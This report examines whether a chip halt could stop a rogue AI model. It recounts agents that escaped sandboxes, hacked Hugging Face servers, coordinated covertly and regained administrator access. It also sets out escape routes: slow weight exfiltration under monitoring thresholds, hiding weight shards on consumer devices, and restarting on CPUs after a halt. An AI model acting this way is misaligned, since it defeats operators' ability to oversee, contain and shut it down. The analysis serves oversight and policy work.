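# Would disabling AI accelerators stop a rogue model that is already running?

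## What a chip halt is and what a running model needs

An AI kill switch is any means of shutting down an artificial intelligence system that malfunctions or acts against its operators' intentions. Some kill switches act on software, by ending a program or revoking its passwords. Others act on hardware, especially accelerators, the chips built for AI arithmetic that fill the datacenters of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A chip halt is any measure that stops accelerators from working, whether by cutting their power, by an operator's command or by a mechanism inside the chip. A rogue model is an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot correct by ordinary means. Large AI models are trained on accelerators and mostly run on them, so a chip halt looks like a way to stop them, but its effect on a rogue model that is already running is less clear.

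Legislators in the US and Britain considered AI kill switches in 2026. In July, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's office cited an OpenAI model that had escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In September, the Senate blocked John Kennedy's separate AI Emergency Button Act (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems and datacenters (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The British government rejected calls for a kill switch (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026).

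Opinions differ widely on whether such a switch could work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes President Trump as saying that people will "always have something to stop them". Giella reported that Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature, because today's systems cannot yet seize computers for themselves and resist shutdown, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall for *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial" and a global one "an almost impossible thing to do".

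Much of this disagreement comes from people picturing different situations. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) that whoever deployed an AI agent can stop it by denying it computing power. But if the agent has spread as a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, he said defenders have to stop every copy at the same time.

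### What a model needs in order to run

A language model consists of numbers called parameters, which are stored in a file called the weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of a word.

Training is the computation that produces or changes the weights. In its main phase, the model predicts the next token in trillions of tokens of text, and a program slightly adjusts the weights after each batch of errors. Inference means running the trained model. The processor combines the tokens so far with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The weights don't change during inference, so one file can supply any number of copies, meaning running instances of the model.

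A CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer and server, can do all of this arithmetic without an accelerator and produce essentially the same text. An accelerator is faster because it does far more multiplications at once and reads its memory much more quickly. The most common accelerators are datacenter GPUs, which were developed from graphics chips. The GPU in a gaming computer is similar but smaller.

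A running model therefore needs:

- its weights, on a storage drive somewhere;
- enough working memory to hold them, because the processor goes back to the parameters for every token;
- a processor;
- electrical power;
- a network connection, if it is to act on the world by logging into servers, sending messages or renting more computers.

A chip halt cuts off a running model's access to both the processor and the accelerator's own memory. Every copy running on the halted chips stops and loses the text it was working on, unless other software had saved it. The model file on the storage drive survives. To restart the model, a person or program has to load that file into another machine with enough memory.

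### Forms of chip halt, from the readiest to the most distant

Operators can shut down their own servers today. Vermeer told Hall, "You literally unplug a cable." Axios described a procedure that OpenAI has built around this since the summer. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. In one real case, an operator withdrew models worldwide. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at scale, so the order led to a de facto global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). But Anthropic was closing a service it controlled, the order concerned who could use the models, and no rogue model was resisting shutdown.

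If the operator refuses, or has lost control of its own systems, the authorities would have to cut the power themselves. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined this option for the United States and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. Even a prompt cut might do little, because in two recent events datacenters that lost their connection to the grid kept running on backup power.

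A cloud provider can cut a customer off, and its billing records already show which accelerators the customer uses and for how many hours. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering review of 20 mechanisms, Ansari (2026) rates monitoring through these records as deployable now. However, a customer turned away by one provider can spread the work over several others. An agent can also hold accounts that no human knows about, and Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already acquired and used such accounts.

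Unlike the measures above, an operating licence stops the chip unless somebody acts to keep it running. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should refuse to run without valid authorisation. An academic proposal covered in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* would put the licence in a small co-processor beside the accelerator and have a regulator renew it periodically. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall a much more frequent check, a keep-alive message that each datacenter chip must receive every minute. Axios reported that versions of the licensing technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

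A licence check that sits in one place on the chip gives an attacker one place to attack. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of checks instead. The design scatters small circuits, or security blocks, across the silicon. Each block does some minor but indispensable job, such as an addition or the routing of a data packet, and does it only while its usage allowance is above zero. The allowance works much like a prepaid electricity meter:

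1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably by way of the chip's owner, to the body that authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs that number with a secret key and sends the result back as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up by a set amount.
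5. Each operation takes one off the allowance, and at zero the block stops working.

The random number is new each time, so an old licence won't work. The public key can check signatures but cannot make them, so the chip holds no secret to steal. A chip that receives no new licence eventually stops. The design has no "off" signal because nobody can reliably send one to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a datacenter GPU.

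The design has some drawbacks as an emergency stop. Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a network failure does not halt legitimate work, but a chip with a fresh licence could then run for days after the authoriser decided to stop it. The main security goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, but one copy of a large model can run on fewer than ten. Anyone who stole the signing keys could also issue unlimited licences, a serious risk if the adversary is an AI that is good at hacking. To guard against this, Petrie proposes having several independent parties sign together.

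On-chip designs of this kind are still proposals. Ansari lists them among the mechanisms that still need research and development, and cites earlier work that found no functional prototypes. The estimate in that review is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the mechanism, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to carry it. If the firms began now, enough chips would have it some time between 2032 and the end of 2034, but accelerators already in service would still lack it.

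### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, stays with the most readily available measures in this range. It would have the Department of Homeland Security require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, including interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

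After such an incident, the department could order a company to take any of these steps. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect during that process, and defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day. Incidents during structured testing do not count, although the Hugging Face breach began in a test.

The bill requires a company to be able to stop its own service but sets no requirements for chips. Stopping the service does not help against a copy on a machine the company does not control. A company ordered to shut down its service must also preserve the model's weights, which is sensible because investigators may need them. The file therefore still exists even after a perfectly executed shutdown.

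As of 30 November 2026 the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wants a vote before this Congress ends in January.

Shutting down a service and halting chips are two of several possible interventions. *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), sorts interventions by level, from the physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control of the switch, who may not be the model's developer. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a datacenter operator can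 disconnect one chip or the whole building.

The right response depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or an account may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its deployer noticing, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that several broader measures may be needed, which would take more coordination and cause more disruption. Whoever gives the order has to know where the problem originates and who can shut it off, and with an escaped agent they may not know. A worldwide chip halt seems to make that search unnecessary, because with every accelerator off, it should not matter which ones the model was using. But the halt would be very disruptive. Papernot warned in RTL Today that as institutions and businesses come to depend on AI, cutting off computing power will also stop their legitimate work.

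### The full halt and the example model

In a full halt, every datacenter accelerator in the world stops at once, while CPUs, gaming GPUs, laptops and phones keep working. Nobody could bring this about today, and any real halt would miss some accelerators because they are in unknown places, under other governments or behind their own generators. Assuming a full halt gives a measure aimed at datacenter chips its best possible case. A rogue model could do anything after a partial halt that it could do after a full one, and would have more hardware. So if the model survives a full halt, poor enforcement cannot be the reason.

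What survives a chip halt depends on the model's size, so the calculations use a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small routing component selects a few groups of parameters to process each token and leaves the rest idle. This model uses 32 billion parameters for each token.

At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, the weights would take up 2,000 GB. Quantization, or storing each parameter in fewer bits, shrinks the file and speeds the model up but loses some accuracy. The example model uses 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, so its file is 500 GB. That fits on a single solid-state drive but would fill most of the memory of seven H100s at 80 GB each. The whole file should be in memory because the next token may require any group of parameters. For each token, though, the processor reads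 only 16 GB of the file (32 billion parameters at half a byte each) and performs about 64 billion multiplications and additions.

Some large open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have had roughly these proportions since 2025. Developers of the strongest closed models usually don't publish how large those models are. If they are much larger, they need more memory, and a halt would affect them more than the example suggests.

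## Where the model is running when the halt comes

The effect of a chip halt on a rogue model depends first on which machines hold the weights. There are three possibilities. The weights may exist only on accelerators that the developer owns or rents, while the model acts on other people's computers over the network. A customer may lawfully hold a copy on hardware that the developer doesn't control. Or the weights may have spread to machines that nobody has identified.

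The victim of an attack sees only commands arriving over the internet, so they may not be able to tell where the model is running. If the weights have never left the developer, turning off one company's chips is enough to stop the model, but copies on unknown machines may not be using datacenter chips at all.

### Weights that never leave the developer

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents escaping their operator's control, and the models' weights seem to have stayed with OpenAI throughout. In its technical report, OpenAI says it was testing how well two models could exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was a research model OpenAI never meant to release.

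The models ran in OpenAI's internal test environment. Agents ran their programs in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The agents got out of their sandboxes and onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, looking for help with their test. They ran commands on 41 of its servers. But those servers only carried out instructions and sent back results, while the model writing the instructions was still running at OpenAI.

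METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. All the agents depended on accelerators that OpenAI could turn off, so halting those chips would have stopped them all at once.

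OpenAI does not say outright whether any weights left its network. Its account of what the agents took lists credentials, private data and source code, but no weights. The largest file size it gives is 731 MB, and the example model's weights would be nearly 700 times larger. An opinion post, *…but have the weights left the server?*, calls on OpenAI to demonstrate that no copy is running on somebody else's computer, though it concedes that such a copy doesn't seem very likely. The agents' apparent motive also counts against an escaped copy. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that all the evidence suggested the models were fixated on solving the test, and a second copy elsewhere would not have helped with that. The request is still reasonable, because the agents eventually gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and OpenAI took a long time to notice them.

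The agents reached the internet in the first minutes of 8 July, and the alert that exposed them came eleven and a half days later, on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it. OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and on-call staff traced it to the same test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that one internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that finding was.

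OpenAI's responders began stopping the test runs five and a half hours after the alert. They didn't finish shutting down all known work involving the research model and its close relatives until 23 July, and on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. So a company with full control of its own hardware took ten days to find every running version of a model family. Halting all its accelerators would have stopped the overlooked version on the first day.

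No single action ended the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack wound down after that. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its own servers. Other agents went on to attack OpenAI's internal systems until OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference of the research model. These steps needed only ordinary software controls. A worldwide chip halt would have added nothing, and nobody knew there was a reason to order one on the days when it could have prevented the most damage.

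Even after every copy has stopped, the things the agents set up remain. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories they had used to exchange messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left and used them to regain administrator access. Planted software and stolen passwords don't need an accelerator, so they would survive a chip halt, and another model or a criminal could use them.

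An agent could also run on company hardware without anyone there having started it. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents that operate autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, it examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start one. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

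The assessment was a limited check on the companies, because each could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its private information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor important to the result. Even so, a rogue deployment of this sort uses the company's own accelerators, so the company can turn them off once it discovers the deployment, which is the difficult part.

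### A lawful copy on somebody else's hardware

Many models run outside their developer's control for ordinary reasons. Colgan and colleagues, the Brown University team that studied power cuts, describe a hypothetical case in which a developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm. The firm trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased datacenter capacity. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the resulting agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access. It extorts payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs that look normal.

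Colgan and colleagues set out six responses in order of escalation, with a reason why each might fail:

| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the firm running it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or passwords that no human knows about |
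| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on infrastructure outside the developer's control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Datacenter operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges and datacenter landlords | Many companies have to act, any missed route is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
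| 6. Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most disruptive response. It matters if the developer won't or can't act, or has lost control of its own systems, or if people can't agree quickly enough that the situation is serious. Colgan and colleagues point out that a hostile AI would try to cause all of these failures at once, by persuading or deceiving the people who would give the order and by tampering with the monitoring they rely on. Having six possible responses is therefore less reassuring against a hostile AI than against an accident.

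A full halt would get around several of these obstacles. The leased accelerators would stop along with all the others, so nobody would first have to identify the firm, contact its datacenter or persuade a judge. Backup generators could keep the building's lights and CPUs on, but not its accelerators. But the weights would still be on the firm's storage drives, and the firm would have the right to use them. It could load them onto ordinary servers in the same building, where the model would run slowly.

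Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has a lawful copy, and the developer may not know who they are. The third response in the table is therefore unavailable from the day of release. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it, as Colgan and colleagues note, so the places that could run a dangerous model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

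Their analysis covers only agents that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere. Some agents, they write, seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

The effect of a chip halt on an agent that moves between machines depends on which parts of it move. The software that directs an agent can be small enough for a phone, while the model that makes its decisions stays in a datacenter and answers over the network. A full halt will stop such an agent however often it changes devices. An agent that takes its weights along has to move a much larger file (500 GB for the example model) and find a machine able to run it. If it succeeds, it no longer needs the original datacenter.

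### Copies on unknown machines

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider what authorities could do about a model that has already spread. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. In their optimistic scenario, the model has reached only a limited number of datacenters, which the authorities can easily locate and shut off. In the pessimistic one, many copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers whose owners usually don't know they have been hijacked.

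The authorities would first have to find the copies. They could trace a model by its IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, or look for text that an AI has written. Barnett and colleagues warn that this could be very difficult or effectively impossible. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the agents sent some of their traffic through somebody else's account, so an investigator who followed the address would have found an uninvolved customer of another company.

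In the optimistic scenario, a full halt would stop the model without anyone having to find the copies, at least for as long as they depended on accelerators. In the pessimistic scenario, it would stop only the copies running on datacenter chips. Barnett and colleagues think it is unclear whether shutting down a model on large numbers of personal computers is technically feasible. They suggest further research on shutting down parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyber weapons that reach almost everywhere.

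They also propose ways to keep a model from getting that far. Cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people, and public campaigns could urge people not to cooperate with a rogue AI. Developers might also build models that run only on particular hardware. Tying a model to datacenter accelerators would greatly strengthen a chip halt, because a stolen copy couldn't run elsewhere. But Barnett and colleagues give this idea their lowest rating for technological readiness, which means that no working prototype exists.

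In the RAND Corporation report *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumes an AI that has spread, or soon will spread, around the world and threatens catastrophe. He examines three drastic measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He leaves out cutting power to datacenters because it is too local.

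The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. One explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The pulses could also cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike.

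The second measure is to shut down the internet. A government could try to corrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, disrupt the one that translates website names into addresses, or physically disconnect key equipment. Vermeer expects this to make it harder for an AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. But the internet has too many redundant routes for a shutdown to be fully effective, and essential services depend on it. A copy that already has its weights and power could also keep running offline, although it could do little beyond its own machine.

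Finally, defenders could release software to fight the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would multiply through computer systems and compete with the AI for resources, and a "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and destroy the rogue AI's copies. Both are speculative, and either could itself get out of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for responding to such emergencies, adds that a hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as the AI it was hunting.

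Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to reliably stop a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that preventing such a spread matters most. A chip halt is worth trying before a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown because it would do far less damage, leaving hospitals, banks and phone networks with most of their computers. But the copies it missed would be on scattered, ordinary machines, where RAND found no dependable way to stop them.

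### How quickly a model could copy itself

Whether a model could reach such machines on its own depends partly on its skill. RepliBench, a set of tests that Britain's AI Security Institute released in 2025, divides the task into stages: obtaining money and computing power, copying the weights out, installing them on a new machine and keeping the copy running there. In tests of this kind, models have generally managed many of the separate steps before they could reliably complete the whole sequence. They could rent a server or copy a file past weak security, but they had more trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running for long. Scores have risen as models have improved.

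A model that scores well on such a test might still fail to steal its own weights from a leading developer, whose security should be much stronger than a mock-up's. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident defeated the security of two real companies without being told to escape. The 2025 results are probably a lower bound on what current models can do.

The copying itself need not take long. Network speeds are in bits and file sizes in bytes, with eight bits to a byte, so the example model's 500 GB comes to 4,000 gigabits. The transfer time is the size divided by the speed:

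| Connection speed | Time to send 500 GB |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | About 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 67 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | Under 7 minutes |

These are best-case times for a connection that carries nothing else, and real transfers would be somewhat slower. Home connections often fall in the range of the first two rows, while datacenter servers commonly have 10 gigabits per second or more.

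Human responses are slow by comparison. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps take the full hour, a transfer at 1 gigabit per second would be about nine-tenths complete by the end, and one at 10 gigabits per second would have finished more than 50 minutes earlier.

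A model could also send data out slowly to avoid attention. OpenAI's agents were online for eleven and a half days before the decisive alert. In that time, they could have sent out a 500 GB file at an average of 4 megabits per second, about the rate of one high-definition video stream. OpenAI now monitors the volume of data on approved connections from its research systems, among other checks, and says it is tightening access to model weights. A strict limit on outgoing traffic would help more than a faster halt, because at 1 megabit per second the same file would take 46 days to send.

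In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) make the general point that containment may be ineffective if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a capable model has broken free but still depends on identifiable computers because it has not yet set up copies elsewhere. A chip halt is most likely to work during that window.

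Even then, the halt might not interrupt the escape. CPUs, storage drives and network equipment can send a file without accelerators, and a full halt leaves them running. If the model had already started the upload, the transfer would continue after the model stopped. The people ordering the halt would also have to cut the network connections.

### Restarting a halted model

A halt doesn't delete the weights, so anyone with access to them can load the model again once the accelerators are re-enabled. The restarted model will have the same abilities and inclinations as before, and it could recover much of its interrupted work from notes saved on a drive.

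The model might restart without anyone deciding to restart it. Datacenter operators commonly use software that resumes interrupted jobs when the hardware recovers. If the rogue model was one of those jobs, the software could restart it too.

For this reason, Gruetzemacher separates containing a rogue AI, which means denying it the infrastructure it needs, from neutralising it, which means removing the threat itself. The AI has to be neutralised before the infrastructure returns. Otherwise, he argues, lifting the containment essentially puts everyone back where they started, with a threat that is likely to be almost as large.

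A hostile model could prepare for a halt. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, it splits its weights into pieces and hides them on a network of consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects signs that the emergency measures are ending, it reassembles the model and starts it with instructions written in advance. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a model running across such a network might be extremely slow. After a chip halt, though, the model could use the network only for storage until faster hardware became available.

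The location of the copies determines what operators can do before turning the chips back on. Because OpenAI knew where its research model's files were, it was able to remove the available copies from their original locations, isolate the model in restricted storage and begin changing the encryption keys. A licensed customer would have to hand over or delete its copy, perhaps under a court order. With an open-weight model, or one that has spread to unknown machines, nobody could confirm that every copy was gone.

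Gruetzemacher identifies only one sure method, which is to leave some or all of the containment in place indefinitely. Replacing the network and computing equipment would also give nearly complete confidence, but he doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence. Datacenter operators would face pressure to reconnect their accelerators much sooner. Once they did, a hidden copy of the model could run again, if it could not already run on other hardware.

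## Running a large model on ordinary processors

After a full halt, a surviving copy of the weights would have to run on a new machine, most obviously a server without an accelerator. Datacenters have many such servers, because websites, databases and payment systems run on CPUs. Whether one can run a large model, and how fast, depends on its memory capacity, how quickly its processor can read that memory and how much arithmetic the processor can do per second.

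### How a model writes one token

A language model is a stack of layers. Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot with almost exactly the proportions of the example model, has 61 of them, according to a practitioner's test, *1T MoE Kimi-K2.5 CPU Inference*. To write one token, the processor works through these steps:

1. It looks up the most recent token in a table and gets a list of several thousand numbers that represents it.
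2. In the first layer, a stage called attention compares this list with stored results for all the earlier tokens and mixes in information from the relevant ones.
3. A router selects a few of the layer's groups of parameters, known as experts. Kimi-K2.5 uses 8 of 384.
4. The processor fetches the selected experts' parameters from memory, multiplies them by the numbers in the list and adds up the results.
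5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 in every remaining layer.
6. It turns the final list into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one.

The next token depends on this one, so the processor ordinarily has to finish all six steps before it can start again.

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. For the example model that is 1 trillion × 4 ÷ 8, or 500 GB. A typical AMD server CPU sold since late 2022 has twelve memory channels. With a 64 GB module in each, it has 768 GB of memory, enough to hold the whole model with more than 250 GB to spare.

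One copy of the model can write no more tokens per second than the memory bandwidth divided by the number of bytes the processor reads per token. Each channel of DDR5-4800 memory makes 4.8 billion 8-byte transfers a second, or 38.4 GB/s, so twelve channels provide 461 GB/s. The example model reads 16 GB per token, so one copy can write at most about 29 tokens, or about 22 words, per second.

The processor's arithmetic speed also limits how fast the model can write. Each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 64 billion operations in all. Writing 29 tokens per second takes about 1.8 trillion operations per second, which a server CPU can manage.

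This result depends heavily on the mixture-of-experts design. If the example model were dense and used all its parameters for every token, the processor would have to read 500 GB per token and would write less than one token per second. CPU servers have plenty of memory but read it slowly compared with accelerators. This suits mixture-of-experts models, which need a lot of memory but read only a small part of it for each token. Main memory also costs about a tenth as much per gigabyte as accelerator memory, according to *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026).

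At 4 bits per parameter, a dense model with 27 billion parameters reads 13.5 GB per token, nearly as much as the example model with 1 trillion parameters. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) reports that such a model generated only 2.36 tokens per second on a 2022 desktop CPU and 0.62 on a 2018 laptop CPU.

### Why long inputs are the weak point

Before a model can write anything, it has to read its input, which may include instructions, documents and the record of its earlier work. The input tokens are all available at the start, so the processor can run thousands of them through a layer together. It fetches each expert once and applies it to every token that uses it.

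Memory bandwidth matters much less when the model processes many input tokens in each pass. The CPU server needs about 1.1 seconds to read the 500 GB file from memory. At 4,096 tokens per pass, an input of 100,000 tokens takes 25 passes, or about 27 seconds of memory reading. But at 64 billion operations per token, the same input requires 6.4 quadrillion operations. That takes the CPU server about 53 minutes at 2 trillion operations per second, and one modern datacenter GPU 16 seconds at a realistic rate of 400 trillion. Both times leave out the arithmetic of attention, which grows faster than the length of the input.

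The assumption of 2 trillion operations per second is fair for a CPU using ordinary instructions, but some CPUs can run much faster. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for running large models partly on CPUs, and reports speeds for the expert layers of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 on a 36-core Intel Xeon. The standard AVX-512 instructions reached 1.8 trillion operations per second. AMX, a set of matrix units that Intel builds into its recent server CPUs, reached 5.4 trillion with existing software. Rearranging the weights in memory to suit AMX raised the rate to 21.3 trillion.

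At that rate, the 100,000-token input would take about five minutes. AMX is part of the CPU, so it would still work after a full halt of accelerators. But not every server has AMX, and software optimised for it may run slowly on other CPUs.

### Agents and their long histories

Slow input processing affects agents most. An agent sends the model a request, runs the command it gets back, adds the result to the history and sends another request. Every request includes the whole history, so the total input grows with the square of the number of turns (*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, 2026).

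Caching avoids most of this work. The attention results for earlier tokens don't change when new text comes after them, so the software can store those results in memory, in the KV cache, and process only the new tokens. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At the median, one call to the model involved 119,000 tokens already in the cache, 875 new input tokens and 214 tokens of output. The cache supplied 95.7% of all input tokens.

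On a CPU that does 2 trillion operations per second, the example model would take 28 seconds to read those 875 new tokens and at least another 7 seconds to write 214 tokens. Without the cache, it would need more than an hour to read the history before each action. At the best AMX rate, reading the new tokens would take under 3 seconds, and reading the full history would take about 6 minutes.

Some agents take in much more new text per call. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) quotes figures from GitHub Copilot's coding agent, with a median input of 68,000 tokens, 63,000 of them cached. The slower CPU would take 2 minutes 40 seconds to process the other 5,000.

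So an agent running on a CPU without AMX could spend most of its time reading, even with a cache. On accelerators, writing takes most of the time. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran agents with two mid-sized models on a pair of datacenter GPUs and found that writing took 91% to 98.6% of the models' time once the cache was working.

Caching fails if anything early in the history changes, because every later result depends on it. In the Kimi-K2.5 test, a changed timestamp or a stray space in the instructions was enough to spoil part of the cache. Agents that rearrange their material at every turn, such as those doing web research, can reuse 1% of it or less. Software also deletes caches that sit idle for too long. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, such failures caused 3.8 times as much reading as new text did.

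An accelerator can rebuild a lost cache quickly. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports that an AMD accelerator running a small model took about 2 seconds to read a 21,600-token history from scratch and 0.15 seconds with the cache. The example model on the slower CPU would need more than 11 minutes to read the same history. A rogue model that restarted on a CPU after a halt would usually face this delay at least once, because its old cache would have been in the halted accelerators' memory.

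The cache also takes up memory and slows text generation, because attention reads all of it for every new token. In the Kimi-K2.5 test, a cache for 32,000 tokens filled about 4 GB. At that rate, a cache for 100,000 tokens would take 13 GB, and the processor would have to read 29 GB per token instead of 16 GB. The example model's maximum speed would then fall from 29 tokens per second to about 16. Other software stores the cache more compactly, so the slowdown can be smaller.

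### Why accelerators serve many requests at once

An accelerator generating text for a single user leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused. The example model needs 4 operations for each byte of weights it reads (64 billion operations for 16 GB). An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. If it sustains 400 trillion operations per second, it can do about 120 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so a single request leaves about 97% of that capacity idle.

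Operators raise total output by batching, which means generating the next token for many requests together. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every request that needs it, so total output rises much faster than the time per token. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) measured this on four AMD accelerators running a model with 284 billion parameters. A single request got 89 tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, each got about 21 tokens per second, but the total was 1,327, about 15 times the single-request rate.

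Newer hardware has the same trade-off between speed for each user and total output per chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested recent Kimi models on Nvidia's GB200 system. Each chip produced 733 tokens per second when each user received 141 tokens per second, and 8,980 when each user received 64.

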